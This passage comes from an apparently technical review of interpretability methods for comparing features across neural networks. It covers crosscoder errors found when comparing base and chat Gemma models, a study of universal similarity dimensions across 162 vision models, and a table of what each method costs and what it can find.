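In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder learns two features for something that both models represent, one for each model. The penalty does not discourage this. If each activation is 1 and each direction has length 1, the penalty is $1\times(1+1)=2$ for one shared feature and $1\times1+1\times1=2$ for two exclusive features.

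Minder and colleagues detect these errors by estimating from the original activations how strongly each feature is present in each model. In the shrinkage example, this would recover the ratio of 0.2. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found that many features that had seemed exclusive to the chat model were present in both.

They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their total size, which substantially reduced both problems. This limit removes the tie in the second example, because a shared feature counts as one feature towards the limit and two exclusive features count as two. It also removes the pressure to shrink weak directions to zero.

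These experiments compare a model with its fine-tuned version, which starts from the same weights. If A and B were trained independently, a direction in A would have no meaning in B, so the check would have to fit a new direction in B to the feature's activations. I expect both errors to affect independently trained networks as well, because the arithmetic behind them doesn't depend on how the models are related.

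### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

SAEs are awkward to use on a large collection of models because each model has its own activation space and there are many thousands of features to match. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* by describing every model in terms of the same images. They used 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, and took activations from the layer just before each model's output.

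For each model, they computed a table $S$ of how similar it makes every pair of images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then approximated the table using 50 non-negative dimensions:

$$S\approx WW^\top,\qquad W\ge0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a dimension and gives every image a loading. If two photographs of animals have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on an animal dimension and no other dimensions in common, their predicted similarity is 0.72. Dimensions from different models are easy to compare because they all refer to the same images.

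Next, they matched the 50 dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model, using the squared cosine similarity of the loadings. Non-negative loadings always have some similarity by chance. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the images 1,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a threshold $t$. They rescaled each real score $q$ to

$$\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

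with negative values set to zero. For instance, a score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.1 becomes 0.33. The *universality* of a dimension is the average of these scores over all the other models.

Universality ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom, so most of the agreement comes from training. Repeating the factorisation on the same model gave a median of 0.84, so the best dimensions reached about 64% of what the method could be expected to find. A stricter comparison would also retrain the model, which would probably lower the 0.84.

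An average of 0.54 could mean that the dimension has a moderately good match in every model, or an excellent match in about half of them and none in the rest.

People who looked at the highest-loading images found the universal dimensions much easier to understand. They saw no common property among the images for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were at least partly about what the objects were, such as animals or food. The model-specific dimensions that people could interpret were more often about visual properties.

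However, removing a model-specific dimension reduced the accuracy of the approximation to a model's similarity table by about as much as removing a universal one. So the models share many interpretable dimensions, but much of how each model organises images is specific to that model.

Mahner and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its universality. This is compatible with the finding by Dravid and colleagues that larger models have more matching neurons, because Mahner and colleagues gave every model 50 dimensions and so couldn't have seen the number of shared features grow with model size.

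The choice of models matters more, because 99 of the 162 models are convolutional networks and many were trained on ImageNet, which favors dimensions common to those models. But the ranking of models changed little when the researchers used random samples of 32 models (a correlation of 0.97 with the original ranking). It changed somewhat more when they left out whole model families (0.83) or used photographs of objects in cluttered scenes (0.81). The results therefore don't depend on a few particular models, though they may depend on the kinds of models people choose to build.

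Like CKA, this method ignores rotations, so networks A and B from the beginning of the section could have identical dimensions. A universal dimension is a pattern over images, so finding it inside a network requires another step, such as fitting a direction in the network's activations to the loadings. Mahner and colleagues note that their non-negative dimensions can't recover features in superposition, which SAEs are meant to find.

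### What each method costs and covers

| Method | What researchers have to fit or train | What it can find | What can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching neurons | Nothing | Features that line up with single units | Inputs and pairing rule |
| CCA and CKA | Nothing beyond a formula | Overall similarity of two layers | Inputs; for CKA, which directions vary most |
| Matching groups of units | Linear predictions | Features that small groups of units share | Tolerance |
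| Matching SAE features | An SAE for each network | Features spread over many units | Seed, dictionary size and sparsity |
| Crosscoder or universal SAE | One dictionary for all the networks | Shared features; a crosscoder also finds exclusive ones | The same settings, and which networks share the dictionary |
| Factoring similarities | 50 dimensions for each network | Patterns over a fixed set of images | Images and number of dimensions |

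Learned dictionaries can be large. An SAE with 131,072 features for a layer 4,096 numbers wide has about 1.07 billion weights in its encoder and decoder. A crosscoder for two such layers has twice as many. Separate SAEs for all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model would have about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model itself. Neuron matching must process many inputs, but it adds no weights and can cover every MLP layer in one search.

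In return, a dictionary can cover features that a search over neurons would miss. That matters because only about 6% of neurons in GPT-2 Small had a close match in another independently trained copy. But an SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the missing part may contain features too.

Matched neurons could also help test SAE dictionaries. If two neurons in different networks respond alike on new inputs and have similar effects when ablated, SAEs trained on those layers should find a matching pair of features for them. If the SAEs don't find one, the problem is probably in the SAEs, since we already know that both networks have the feature.
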